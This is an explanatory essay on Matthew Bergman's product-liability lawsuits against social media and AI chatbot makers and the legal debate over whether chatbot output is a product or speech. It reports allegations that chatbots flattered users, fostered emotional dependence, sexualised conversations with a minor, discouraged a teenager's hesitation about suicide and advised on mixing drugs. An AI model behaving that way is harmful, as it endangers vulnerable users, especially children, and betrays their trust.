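# Matthew Bergman's comparisons of AI chatbot makers to tobacco and asbestos companies

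## Bergman's career and what the asbestos and tobacco lawsuits established

Matthew Bergman, an American trial lawyer, argues that technology companies knowingly sell dangerous products and hide the danger from users, as asbestos and tobacco companies did. He first made the comparison about social media companies and has since extended it to AI chatbot makers, largely through lawsuits.

TIME's 2025 profile, *The Lawyer Suing Social-Media Companies On Behalf of Kids*, recounts that Bergman tried his first asbestos case for the defence, while at a large Seattle firm, and two years later switched to representing the people who were sick. He spent 30 years suing asbestos companies, came to run one of the leading asbestos practices in the Pacific Northwest and recovered more than $1 billion for his clients. Much of the work was taking testimony from people who might die before their trials began.

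In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked the company's internal research, told Congress that Facebook knew its products put children's mental health at risk. Bergman had never litigated an internet case, according to Pirate Wires. A month after the testimony he founded the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a firm that sues technology companies on behalf of children and their families. He told the Guardian, in an interview the Taipei Times reprinted in 2024, that he wanted to stop people from becoming victims instead of only compensating them afterwards. By November 2025 he had more than 4,000 clients, and his firm was suing social media companies and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

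### The law of defective products

In both careers, Bergman has worked in product liability, the law that makes those who make or sell a product pay for injuries caused by its defects. *Assaulting the Citadel of Section 230 Immunity* (Bergman, 2023) traces this law to an 1842 English case in which the judges rejected a coachman's claim over injuries from a defective mail coach because he had no contract with the man he was suing. American courts followed that rule until 1916, when New York's highest court let a motorist sue Buick over a collapsed wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The injured person still had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, which was often impossible.

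Strict liability, meaning liability for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless, removed that burden. Roger Traynor, a California judge, proposed it in 1944 in the case of a waitress who cut her hand when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded. He reasoned that a manufacturer can foresee some hazards, prevent others, insure against the rest and spread the cost over all its customers, while an injured person can do none of this. Courts in New Jersey and California adopted the idea in the early 1960s.

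Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, handled insulation containing asbestos, a mineral fibre, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a day he blew the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". Product liability let him sue the manufacturers directly, without needing a contract with them. Under strict liability, he did not have to prove that any of them had been careless, but he did have to show that the insulation was defective and had made him ill.

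A plaintiff could try to show a defect in two ways. A design defect is a danger built into every unit of a product that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. All asbestos insulation could give off the same dust, so a lawyer claiming a design defect would argue that the makers should have used another fibre. A failure to warn is selling a product without telling users about risks the maker knew or should have known about. Borel's lawyers claimed a failure to warn. Borel testified that he knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs, and no manufacturer had told them otherwise.

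Even under strict liability, most courts hold a company liable for failing to warn only if the danger was foreseeable, because nobody can warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered. What the company knew therefore still matters. Asbestos makers argued that the science of the day could not have revealed the danger, and in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991) the California Supreme Court allowed them to present that defence to juries. Much of the asbestos litigation was therefore about when the danger was known or could have been discovered.

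### How the asbestos makers came to lose

Borel sued eleven manufacturers in 1969, after doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. He later developed mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before the trial. The jury found the six remaining defendants strictly liable and set the damages at $79,436.24. The defendants appealed, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968.

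The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). The court pointed to a case of asbestosis that an English doctor had described in 1924 and to many later studies. The defendants' own expert witness agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s. In 1965 the physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 insulation workers around New York and found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in more than nine in ten of those with over forty years in the trade.

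Two parts of the judgment applied well beyond asbestos. The court held a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so it had to keep up with the science and test its own product. There was evidence that none of the defendants had ever tested how its insulation affected the men who installed it. The court also accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify selling it despite the danger, but said that a worker still had the right to decide whether to take the risk, which he could not do without a warning.

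The defendants also disputed causation, because nobody could tell whose dust had scarred Borel's lungs. The judges answered that asbestosis is cumulative, so a jury could find that each company had caused some of the injury. Because nobody could divide the injury among the companies, the plaintiff could collect the full damages from any one of them. That reasoning depended on the undisputed fact that Borel had asbestosis from inhaling asbestos.

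*Borel* did not establish a cover-up. The plaintiff's evidence of what the makers should have known came from published research, and the jury found none of them grossly negligent. Other juries continued to side with the industry. Ron Motley, a South Carolina lawyer who represented sick workers in the 1970s, kept losing because defence lawyers persuaded jurors that the companies had only recently learned of the danger, according to *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a Reuters investigation reprinted in Claims Journal.

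In 1978, Motley found in a public court file in Newark an inventory of evidence from another worker's lawsuit. It led him to a carton of papers that had belonged to Sumner Simpson, a former president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. The Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted Simpson's correspondence at length in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp.* (1986). At Simpson's request, the trade magazine *Asbestos* had published nothing on asbestosis. In 1935 its editor asked whether it was time for an article about the industry's efforts to reduce the risk. Simpson forwarded the request to Vandiver Brown, the secretary of Johns-Manville, commenting that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown agreed that asbestosis should receive "the minimum of publicity". In 1941 Brown told Simpson that the editor would probably leave out a review of a book linking asbestos to lung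 disease. Minutes of a 1933 meeting between the two companies recorded a "past policy of keeping this matter confidential".

Doctors had been publishing research on asbestosis for years, but the letters were evidence that executives understood it and tried to keep it from readers in their own trade.

That evidence helped plaintiffs win punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter, in addition to compensation. James Fischer, the plaintiff in the New Jersey case, had bagged and ground asbestos between 1938 and 1945. In failure-to-warn claims, New Jersey law assumed that the manufacturer knew of the danger, so Fischer could have won compensation without the letters. Punitive damages required proof that the companies had actually known of the risk to others and deliberately disregarded it. The jury awarded Fischer and his wife $91,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages,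 of which Johns-Manville owed $240,000. In another case, *Jackson v. Johns-Manville*, the jury awarded $391,500 in compensation and imposed $500,000 in punitive damages on Johns-Manville.

The companies fought to keep the papers from juries. In 1984 three Fifth Circuit judges ruled in *Jackson* that the trial judge should have excluded three of the letters, as the court noted in *Hansen v. Johns-Manville Products Corporation*. The full court then voted to rehear *Jackson*, which cancelled the ruling.

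Motley had meanwhile shared the papers with other lawyers, a newspaper reporter and a member of Congress. The industry had been lobbying for a bill to make taxpayers pay part of the workers' claims, but the bill died. Lawyers writing in Mealey's count more than 140 companies that have since gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos. Trust funds set up in the bankruptcies have paid out more than $30 billion.

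A lawyer would struggle to repeat Motley's discovery now. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld orders keeping pretrial evidence confidential, and since 2000 the federal rules have kept most such evidence out of the public file. Insiders who release a company's research on their own initiative, as Haugen did, are therefore more useful to plaintiffs.

### How tobacco differed

Cigarette makers avoided losing in court for much longer. Reason's *To Err Is…* (1988) reported that smokers had filed more than 300 injury suits since 1954 before a plaintiff won a verdict in 1988. The jury awarded $400,000 to the widower of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, but three of the six jurors soon said they had decided wrongly. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the family eventually gave up the case.

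Asbestos companies had argued that nobody knew of the danger, but tobacco lawyers could argue that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it, especially after 1966, when every American packet carried a warning. The companies still disputed in public that science had proved the harm, but this argument served them well in court. Borel, who had no warning and needed the work, was a far more sympathetic plaintiff than a smoker who had ignored a warning.

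Addiction was the weak point in that defence, because a person who cannot easily stop is not choosing freely. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified before a congressional subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on internal papers a paralegal had copied from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel called nicotine an addictive drug and said the company was in the business of selling it.

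That May, Mississippi became the first state to sue the industry. It sought the money it had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies could not easily argue that the state had chosen the risk, as they could with a smoker. More than forty states eventually brought similar suits, with Motley among their lawyers, and Minnesota's suit forced the companies to make millions of pages of their documents public.

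Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for roughly $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette makers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue annual payments after that. They gave up cartoon characters, billboards, advertising on public transport and branded merchandise, and agreed not to market to young people. They also had to close the industry's lobbying institute and its research council, publish the documents from the lawsuits online and pay for a foundation to discourage smoking. In return the states dropped their claims. Individual smokers received nothing from the deal and kept their right to sue.

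The agreement is weaker precedent than its size suggests, because no jury decided the states' claims and a settlement binds only those who sign it. Unlike *Borel*, the tobacco suits gave later plaintiffs a strategy rather than a rule they could cite. The suits showed that public plaintiffs with large medical bills and the companies' own documents could force changes in how an industry sold its product, even after individual customers had lost in court for forty years.

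### Section 230 and *Lemmon v. Snap*

Neither industry had the protection that Section 230, a 1996 US law, gives online services against liability for content supplied by others. Its central sentence bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of that content, and courts have read those words broadly. Bergman lists rulings that protected a site carrying advertisements for child sex trafficking, a platform that matched drug dealers with buyers, and Facebook when it carried posts by terrorist groups. He compares the law to the old rule that defeated the injured coachman's suit. Section 230 also defeated suits that treated Myspace and Grindr as defective products.

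*Lemmon v. Snap* gave plaintiffs a way around Section 230. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, ran off the road. Shortly before the crash one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which showed the user's speed on a picture. Many users believed that the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The parents of two of the men sued Snapchat's maker, Snap, for negligent design, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

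In May 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reinstated the parents' lawsuit against Snap. The judges reasoned that Snap had built the filter and the reward system itself, and that the parents' claim did not depend on anything another user had posted. They said the duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from a publisher's duties, and Snap could have met it without monitoring or removing anyone's messages. The judges did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash.

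The speed filter was an easy case because the danger came from the feature alone. A recommendation algorithm that shows a depressed teenager one video about suicide after another is harder to classify, since the company designed the algorithm but other people made the videos. Bergman's firm focuses its complaints on how the companies designed their products. By November 2025, courts had allowed roughly 1,500 of his social media cases to proceed despite Section 230, according to TIME's profile. In March 2026, a California jury found that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had been a substantial factor in a young user's depression and anxiety. The award against Meta and YouTube was $6 million, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew Bergman Recognized in The Trial Lawyer Magazine* (2026).

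## What Bergman says the industries have in common

Bergman's first comparisons concerned only social media. In July 2022, eight months after founding SMVLC, he hosted a webinar for trial lawyers titled "Will Social Media Litigation Become the Next Tobacco War?", according to Pirate Wires. That September he told an interviewer that Frances Haugen's leak "was the Sumner Simpson Papers all over again".

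In the Simpson letters, asbestos executives agreed to keep a disease out of their trade magazine. Haugen's documents showed that Facebook had commissioned studies suggesting its apps harmed teenagers, particularly girls, and had kept putting engagement ahead of their safety. Pirate Wires said the documents fell short of proving that the company knew. Unlike the Simpson letters, though, they show that a company had studied how its product affected its users, which helps Bergman. The insulation makers in *Borel* had apparently never done so.

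### Section 230 and the coachman

In his 2023 law review article, which is also about social media, Bergman argues that Section 230 has spared the companies the cost of many of the injuries their products caused, as a rule called privity once did for American manufacturers. Under that rule, which defeated the injured coachman in 1842, only someone who had a contract with the maker could sue. The judges in the coachman's case feared that without it there would be no end to such lawsuits.

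Bergman's analogy rests on a theory of legal history that he first published in 1991. He argues that when a new technology upsets existing social and economic relationships, the law loosens people's obligations to one another to allow the change. Once society has absorbed the technology, courts impose new obligations to limit the damage. Social media fits this pattern reasonably well, since Section 230 was already 26 years old when he wrote about it. Chatbots fit less well because they are still in the disruptive phase, when, by his account, the law tends to treat an industry leniently.

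The two rules also differ in that judges created privity and could abandon it, while Congress enacted Section 230. Bergman replies that judges are responsible for how far Section 230 reaches. *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman*, which he gave to a Senate committee in March 2026, traces the broad reading to *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court decision, and says the statute nowhere mentions sweeping immunity. But the statute bars liability under any state law inconsistent with it, so judges have less freedom to narrow it than they had with privity.

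In the article, Bergman proposes strict liability as the remedy, reasoning that a company that has to pay for injuries will design a safer product. He also quotes the judge Richard Posner, who says that liability raises the price of a dangerous product, so customers switch to safer ones even if they know nothing about the danger. That price effect cannot occur with free services, which include most social media, so the case for strict liability there depends much more on whether the threat of damages changes what the company builds.

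### The parallels and differences he listed in 2024

Bergman gave his fullest account of the comparison in a Guardian interview, which the Taipei Times reprinted, shortly before social media executives were due to testify at a Senate hearing on 31 January 2024. He was again talking about social media, and he named three parallels with asbestos.

Bergman said that people at first welcomed both asbestos and social media, and that each then caused a public health crisis. Asbestos caused disease among workers, while social media caused poor mental health, suicidal thinking and sexual abuse among the young. In both industries, he said, internal documents showed that the companies knew of the harm. He believed asbestos companies "took the hits that they did" because their documents proved they had knowingly exposed workers to a deadly product. That fairly explains the punitive damages, although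 Borel had won compensation without any secret documents.

The early enthusiasm for both products adds little to the argument, because people have also welcomed many harmless products. The argument depends mostly on the harm and the documents.

Asked about tobacco, Bergman drew two more parallels. Cigarette makers had manipulated nicotine levels to make their products more addictive, and he said social media companies had designed their algorithms for the same purpose. Cigarette makers had also marketed to young people, knowing that lifelong smokers often start in their teens. He hoped the coming hearing would be as important as the tobacco executives' appearance before Congress in 1994.

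He also conceded three differences from asbestos:

- **Latency.** Asbestos disease typically appeared decades after the misconduct that caused it. Social media, he said, has no latency period.
- **The victims.** His asbestos clients had not known about the asbestos, but they understood that they might have to do dangerous work to support a family. Children cannot weigh costs and benefits in that way.
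- **Addiction.** Nobody is addicted to asbestos.

Bergman thinks these differences make social media "much more morally reprehensible". He told the Guardian that the industry made asbestos companies and their chief executives "look like a bunch of Boy Scouts", a line he had used in 2022. He did not explain why the lack of a latency period makes the conduct worse. Presumably an executive who can see the harm while the product is still on sale has less excuse than one whose customers fall ill thirty years later, and can less easily use the asbestos makers' old defence that nobody could have known.

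Bergman needs both analogies because asbestos wasn't addictive and smokers seemed to have chosen their risk. A child who becomes addicted to a chatbot before she is old enough to judge the danger is dependent like a smoker and deserves the same sympathy as an asbestos worker.

This makes addiction central to Bergman's argument. He told the Guardian that a 14-year-old's dopamine response to a "like" resembles an older person's response to a small dose of cocaine. He was more careful in his Senate testimony two years later, acknowledging that gambling is the only behavioural addiction in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. He also described a three-year study of sixth- and seventh-grade children, in which the brains of those who habitually checked social media came to respond differently when they anticipated social feedback. He said this "suggests" that repeated use may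 be conditioning the children's brains. The study is a reason to worry about heavy use, but it does not support the comparison with cocaine.

Bergman was frank with the Guardian about how novel the legal argument was. He described adapting product liability ideas from the 1950s to modern products as "pouring old wine into new bottles".

### From social media to chatbots

In October 2024 Bergman used the same law to sue Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. His client was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February. For months Sewell had carried on a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*.

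Bergman recalled the case in FT Tech Tonic's *Artificial intimacy* (2026), a podcast episode about chatbots and teenagers, and said he had realised that this was "the incarnation of evil". The presenter said it went beyond anything Bergman had seen in more than 30 years of practice, including his asbestos career. Bergman attributed the 14-year-old boy's death to the effect of the platform's deliberate design on his changing brain. He had made the same point about children's vulnerability when he compared social media with asbestos.

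On 16 September 2025 his firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed three more lawsuits against Character.AI, its founders and Google. In the firm's press release, Bergman accused Character.AI and its developers of "knowingly" designing chatbots to imitate human relationships, exploit vulnerable children and do them psychological harm. He was alleging that the harm was part of the design, which is a graver accusation than failing to warn.

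The allegations in those suits closely resemble the tobacco comparisons. The suits allege that chatbots use emojis, typing errors and emotional language to make children dependent, much as Bergman says social media algorithms do. They also allege that characters from anime, Harry Potter and Marvel attracted children and won their trust, which recalls the cartoon characters that cigarette makers gave up in 1998. They accuse Google of misleading parents with an app store rating that presented Character.AI as safe for 13-year-olds. The press release does not mention tobacco or asbestos.

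Two months later, *The Lawyer Suing Social-Media Companies On Behalf of Kids* covered both halves of Bergman's practice. TIME reported that SMVLC had just filed seven suits against OpenAI, three of them over people whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged to kill themselves. The complaints accused OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with and flatter its users.

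In the same profile, Bergman said that asbestos companies had known how deadly their products were, had concealed the proof on purpose and had "skewed the scientific literature". He added, "That's exactly what the social-media companies were doing." He was speaking only of social media, not OpenAI. He also accused the companies of distorting the science, which he had not done in his comments to the Guardian.

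His Senate testimony of March 2026 contains the best support for that accusation, and it too concerns social media. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, began Project MYST, a study meant to follow 4,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17. It combined survey answers with Meta's records of what they did on its platforms, which outside researchers cannot normally see. The study found that children who had experienced adverse events were more prone to "problematic use", and that parents' time limits and safety tools made no difference. Bergman says Meta never published the results, which became public only when lawyers used them in the Los Angeles trial that ended in a verdict against Meta and YouTube.

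According to other Meta papers that he quotes, one aim of such research was to "deflate the conversations" about research claiming that social media causes mental health problems. Managers also asked staff not to use the acronym MYST, because a catchy name would make the study more interesting if it leaked. These papers resemble the secretive Simpson letters much more closely than Haugen's documents do.

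Bergman selected these documents as a lawyer for the plaintiffs, and the findings he describes are narrower than his conclusion. They identify which children are more likely to develop a problem with social media, but they do not establish that social media made those children depressed. He told the senators that the leaked papers he read in 2021 revealed misconduct that made all his earlier cases "pale by comparison".

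In *Making Social Media Safer*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Children and Screens, a group that studies children's use of digital media, Bergman said internal documents had established that social media platforms were addictive by design, "no different than the tobacco companies manipulating nicotine levels in cigarettes". His Senate testimony gives the example of a red dot that Snap put on the icon for its Spotlight video feed in 2023. The dot disappeared when a user tapped it and came back every 60 minutes, whether or not there was anything new. Spotlight's daily users rose from 53 million to 71 million.

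A company that adjusts a feature and measures how many more people return is acting somewhat like a cigarette maker that adjusts nicotine levels. But the figures show only that more people opened Spotlight, not that they became addicted.

Bergman also explained his economic argument to Children and Screens with the example of a carmaker that could save $50 million a year by fitting bad brakes. He said even the greediest company would fit good ones if lawsuits over bad brakes would cost it more than that, but it would have no financial reason to if the law made it immune from such claims. He said hostile hearings, newspaper exposés and warnings from the companies' own employees had failed to change social media, and that only the cost of injuries would. When asked about AI, he replied that his firm had been expanding into chatbots for the past year and a half.

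### The "intimacy economy"

Bergman said social media and chatbot companies both try to hook people for profit, but in different ways. He made the comparison in Hepburn's *California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case*, a CrisisTalk podcast interview recorded the month after the March 2026 verdict. In his account, social media runs on an "attention economy", in which more time on the platform means more advertising. Chatbots run on an "intimacy economy", in which the company profits from users' emotional bonds with the machine. As a bond grows stronger, the company learns more about what moves that person to buy things and has more ways to manipulate them. He called chatbots "much more pernicious" than social media for this reason.

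If he is right, users' attachment to the product increases from asbestos, which created none, to cigarettes, then social media, then chatbots. A smoker may crave nicotine, but a chatbot can tell its users that it loves them. In the interview, however, Bergman cited no internal document showing that a chatbot maker uses emotional attachment to influence what people buy. As he presented it, the intimacy economy describes the companies' incentives.

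Bergman said that chatbots that pose as human companions are dangerous, and that Google researchers had warned about this in 2020. He thought a chatbot that only supplies information might make its users intellectually lazy but was unlikely to cause severe mental health problems. He proposed that chatbots switch off for people in a suicidal spiral, as an app locks out someone who keeps entering the wrong password. When told that chatbots struggle to recognise such people, he answered, "If you can't get it right, don't do it at all."

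Bergman's concession about informational chatbots makes chatbots as a class look less like asbestos. Asbestos makers would have had to change the material to sell harmless insulation, but by Bergman's account a chatbot's danger comes from particular features, which a company could leave out. This helps him in court, where he needs to point to a reasonable alternative design. A chatbot that answers questions without pretending to love the user is an obvious candidate, at least for users who wanted information. It is a poorer substitute for those who wanted companionship or a story.

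Bergman also praised Character.AI, one of the companies he had sued. He said it had made "very significant" progress and was taking responsibility as nobody else in the industry was, although it had taken a lawsuit to get it there. By then the company had restricted open-ended conversations for minors. Bergman can cite this progress as evidence that lawsuits make products safer, though Character.AI was also under pressure from the public and legislators. The progress is also hard to reconcile with a portrayal of executives as worse than those of the asbestos companies, who fought for decades to deny what they knew.

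Bergman also said that with a chatbot "there is no third party involved", since the user is talking to the company's own machine. If courts accept this description, Section 230 will not shield chatbot makers, and Bergman will not need the privity analogy against them.

Asbestos and tobacco do not come up in the CrisisTalk interview. Bergman was also a guest on the legal podcast Opening Arguments on 4 May 2026, but the episode's title, *Is Social Media the Asbestos of the Internet?*, refers to social media, and the published description does not mention chatbots. In these statements about chatbots, then, he makes the same accusations he makes against social media (deliberate design, dependence, young victims) without naming the older industries. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, a Capitol Forum opinion piece, explicitly likens the makers of AI chatbots to tobacco executives and says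 OpenAI knew about sycophancy before ChatGPT's broad release.

### The argument as numbered premises

Bergman has made his case in interviews, testimony and lawsuits over several years. Applied to chatbots, it comes to six premises:

1. A chatbot is a product, and its maker chooses how it is designed.
2. Some of those design choices, above all the imitation of human intimacy, cause serious psychological harm and deaths.
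3. The makers knew of the danger, or should have known, and released the product without adequate warning.
4. Many users could not freely accept the risk, because they were children, did not know about it or had become dependent.
5. The makers could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost.
6. Companies make their products safer when they have to pay for the injuries, and criticism alone does not move them.

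He concludes that courts should hold chatbot makers liable under the same law that they applied to asbestos.

He does not need all six to win a lawsuit. A design defect claim under strict liability does not require proof that the company was careless, and a failure-to-warn claim can succeed even if no safer design was available. The claim that only money changes corporate behaviour is an argument about policy, which a jury can ignore.

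Neither kind of claim requires a cover-up, so a chatbot maker could lose in court for carelessness alone. The comparison with Sumner Simpson and the tobacco executives fits only if the company understood the danger and kept quiet about it or denied it, which is what made those men notorious.

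## Whether a chatbot is a product like asbestos or a form of speech

Asbestos dust scars the lungs of people who breathe enough of it, whatever they believe about it, while a chatbot's words can harm only someone who reads and responds to them. Critics of Bergman's lawsuits say this difference takes chatbots out of product liability and puts them under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. If they are right, his argument fails in court, however badly the companies behaved, because it depends on product liability law covering chatbots.

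### Goldman's objections

Eric Goldman, who teaches technology law at Santa Clara University, has made this objection for several years, at first about social media. In *The Lawyer Suing Social-Media Companies On Behalf of Kids*, he said product liability was made for physical products that injure people, such as Coke bottles that explode. Roger Traynor proposed strict liability in a case about an exploding Coke bottle, but none of his reasons requires the product to be a physical object.

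Goldman's stronger point in that profile was that online platforms cannot prevent the harms, so liability would leave them with "legally unmanageable" risks. A bottler can test its glass, and a sound bottle is safe for practically everyone, but a platform carries posts from millions of strangers to millions of others. A chatbot maker has more control because its own system writes every reply, but it cannot read the replies in advance, and the same sentence may comfort one user and harm another.

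Speaking of social media and Section 230, Goldman also called Bergman's separation of design from content "illusory", Pirate Wires reported in 2023. He argues that if an algorithm sends a girl one video after another about eating disorders, the videos are the problem. Bergman answered this kind of objection in his interview with Hepburn, saying that it does not matter what an addictive algorithm shows a child, "as long as that content is what triggers an addictive dopamine cycle". With that condition, Bergman concedes part of Goldman's point, because only some content triggers the cycle.

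The design and the words are even harder to separate with chatbots, because the same company supplies both. In *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a New York Times article that The Star reprinted in May 2026, Goldman said that people at every chatbot company decide what information goes in and what comes out, much as publishers do. On this view, the First Amendment protects those people as if the chatbot were a book and its engineers had written it.

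Bergman replies that no human mind forms a chatbot's output. He told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot is "purely a process of statistical correlation" (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, 2025). Its developers set some rough parameters, he said, and then "it's on its own".

This is in tension with his accusation that the companies deliberately built chatbots to manipulate children. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brings many of these suits alongside Bergman's firm, calling ChatGPT "a product designed by people to manipulate and distort reality". Both lawyers can be right, because a company can give a chatbot a tendency to flatter without choosing any of its sentences. But the more exactly they describe the personality a company gave its chatbot, the more the company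 resembles a novelist inventing a character.

### A mushroom guide, an air chart and a song

The critics' main precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They fell so ill that both needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher. The court held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them.

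The court made an exception for aeronautical charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), it had accepted a finding that a chart for landing at Las Vegas was a defective product. The chart's figures were correct, but two drawings used different scales, which could mislead a pilot. The *Winter* judges compared such a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. They added that software might also count as a product if it fails to work as designed.

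A chatbot could count as either a product or a form of speech. The parents of Sam Nelson, a California student who died in May 2025, are suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had advised him on mixing drugs. He had relied on dangerous information, as the mushroom hunters did with their book, but ChatGPT fitted its advice to his weight and to what he had taken that night. In that respect, he was using it much as a pilot uses a chart.

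A companion chatbot is less like a compass, because its users want the conversation itself. This complicates Bergman's argument, since the exception for charts best fits chatbots that supply information, which he considers relatively harmless, while the companion chatbots he thinks most dangerous look more like fiction.

Character.AI relied on a different case, a lawsuit over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court ruled against them, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs.

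The parents had cited an earlier case in which a radio station lost. Its disc jockey had offered prizes to listeners who found him as he drove around Los Angeles, and two teenagers racing after him forced a motorist off the road. The *McCollum* judges distinguished that case because the station had urged its listeners on live, whereas Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and had no exchange with any particular listener. A chatbot does exchange messages with each user, which suggests a way to distinguish Character.AI's case from *McCollum*, the precedent the company cited.

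Ted Mermin, who runs a consumer law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Times that AI has nothing to do with tobacco, but that "the law is built by analogy". Product liability did grow that way, from cars to bottles to insulation. But the same reason for liability has to apply in both cases, and *Winter* gives a reason not to extend it to ideas. Alexandra Lahav, a Cornell law professor, said the chatbot cases are "on the line between speech and a product", and that the difficulty is deciding whether the user or the company is responsible for what follows a conversation.

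### How far the First Amendment reaches

Clay Calvert, who writes on free speech for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the First Amendment may be the ultimate issue. If a chatbot is not a product, a plaintiff loses the strict liability claims but can still sue for negligence. Calvert argues that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and that most negligence claims would therefore probably fail too, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement.

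Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is more worried about what governments would do if courts held that chatbot output is not speech. She told Bloomberg Government that officials could then impose "viewpoint based restrictions", such as ordering chatbots to recognise only two genders. She also said that users have a right to receive information. She compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011 when it struck down a ban on selling violent games to children.

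Branum's warning is a problem for Bergman's broadest reply. If a chatbot's sentences are mere statistics, the Constitution protects them from neither censorship nor a grieving parent's lawsuit. But Bergman does not need that reply, because he also argues that people can already sue over some kinds of speech. In an answer to Hepburn that was mostly about social media, he gave the examples of defamation and of an employer who subjects staff to racist or sexist diatribes. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, made a similar point about chatbots, noting that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

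Courts have begun to apply defamation law to AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. A radio host lost a defamation suit against OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. These cases support Bergman's claim that a company can be liable for a chatbot's words. They give less support to strict liability, because defamation requires a false statement and, ordinarily, proof of fault.

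Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution objects to letting juries decide such questions. He told Bloomberg that most great literature manipulates the emotions and that *Romeo and Juliet* makes teenage suicide romantic. He does not think a jury should decide whether that was unreasonable, given that almost everyone in the audience goes home unharmed. Unlike a play, though, a chatbot responds individually to each user, including unhappy teenagers.

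Bergman answered the free speech argument by calling it "repugnant" to suppose that a child has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator". His argument is stronger for sexual conversations than for ones about suicide. The Supreme Court has long let states keep some sexual material from children, but in the video game case it refused to extend that rule to violence.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

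Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first to test these arguments on a chatbot. Her son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI in April 2023. She says he then quit his basketball team, fell behind at school and shut himself in his room, and that a tutor and a therapist could not help. He was in love with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character, and he told it he was thinking of suicide. According to the complaint, the chatbot asked him about it, and when he gave a reason for hesitating, it replied that this was not a good reason.

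The court's opinion also records Sewell's last conversation with the character. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces it. In messages that did not mention death, Sewell asked what would happen if he came home to her right now, and the chatbot begged him to.

In January 2025 Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment bars liability for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly leads to suicide, and that product liability does not apply to services or intangible ideas. Federal judge Anne Conway in Orlando ruled on 21 May 2025. When ruling on a request to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the claim.

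Conway agreed with Character.AI that courts do not generally treat ideas and words as products, and cited a case in which a judge refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a product after a stabbing. She also cited a Florida ruling, in a case where a Lyft driver hit someone, that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

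She let the claims for design defects and failure to warn continue, including those against Google as an alleged component supplier. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as Futurism reported.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. Her decision on this point was narrower than many headlines implied, and it left open whether the output could be speech.

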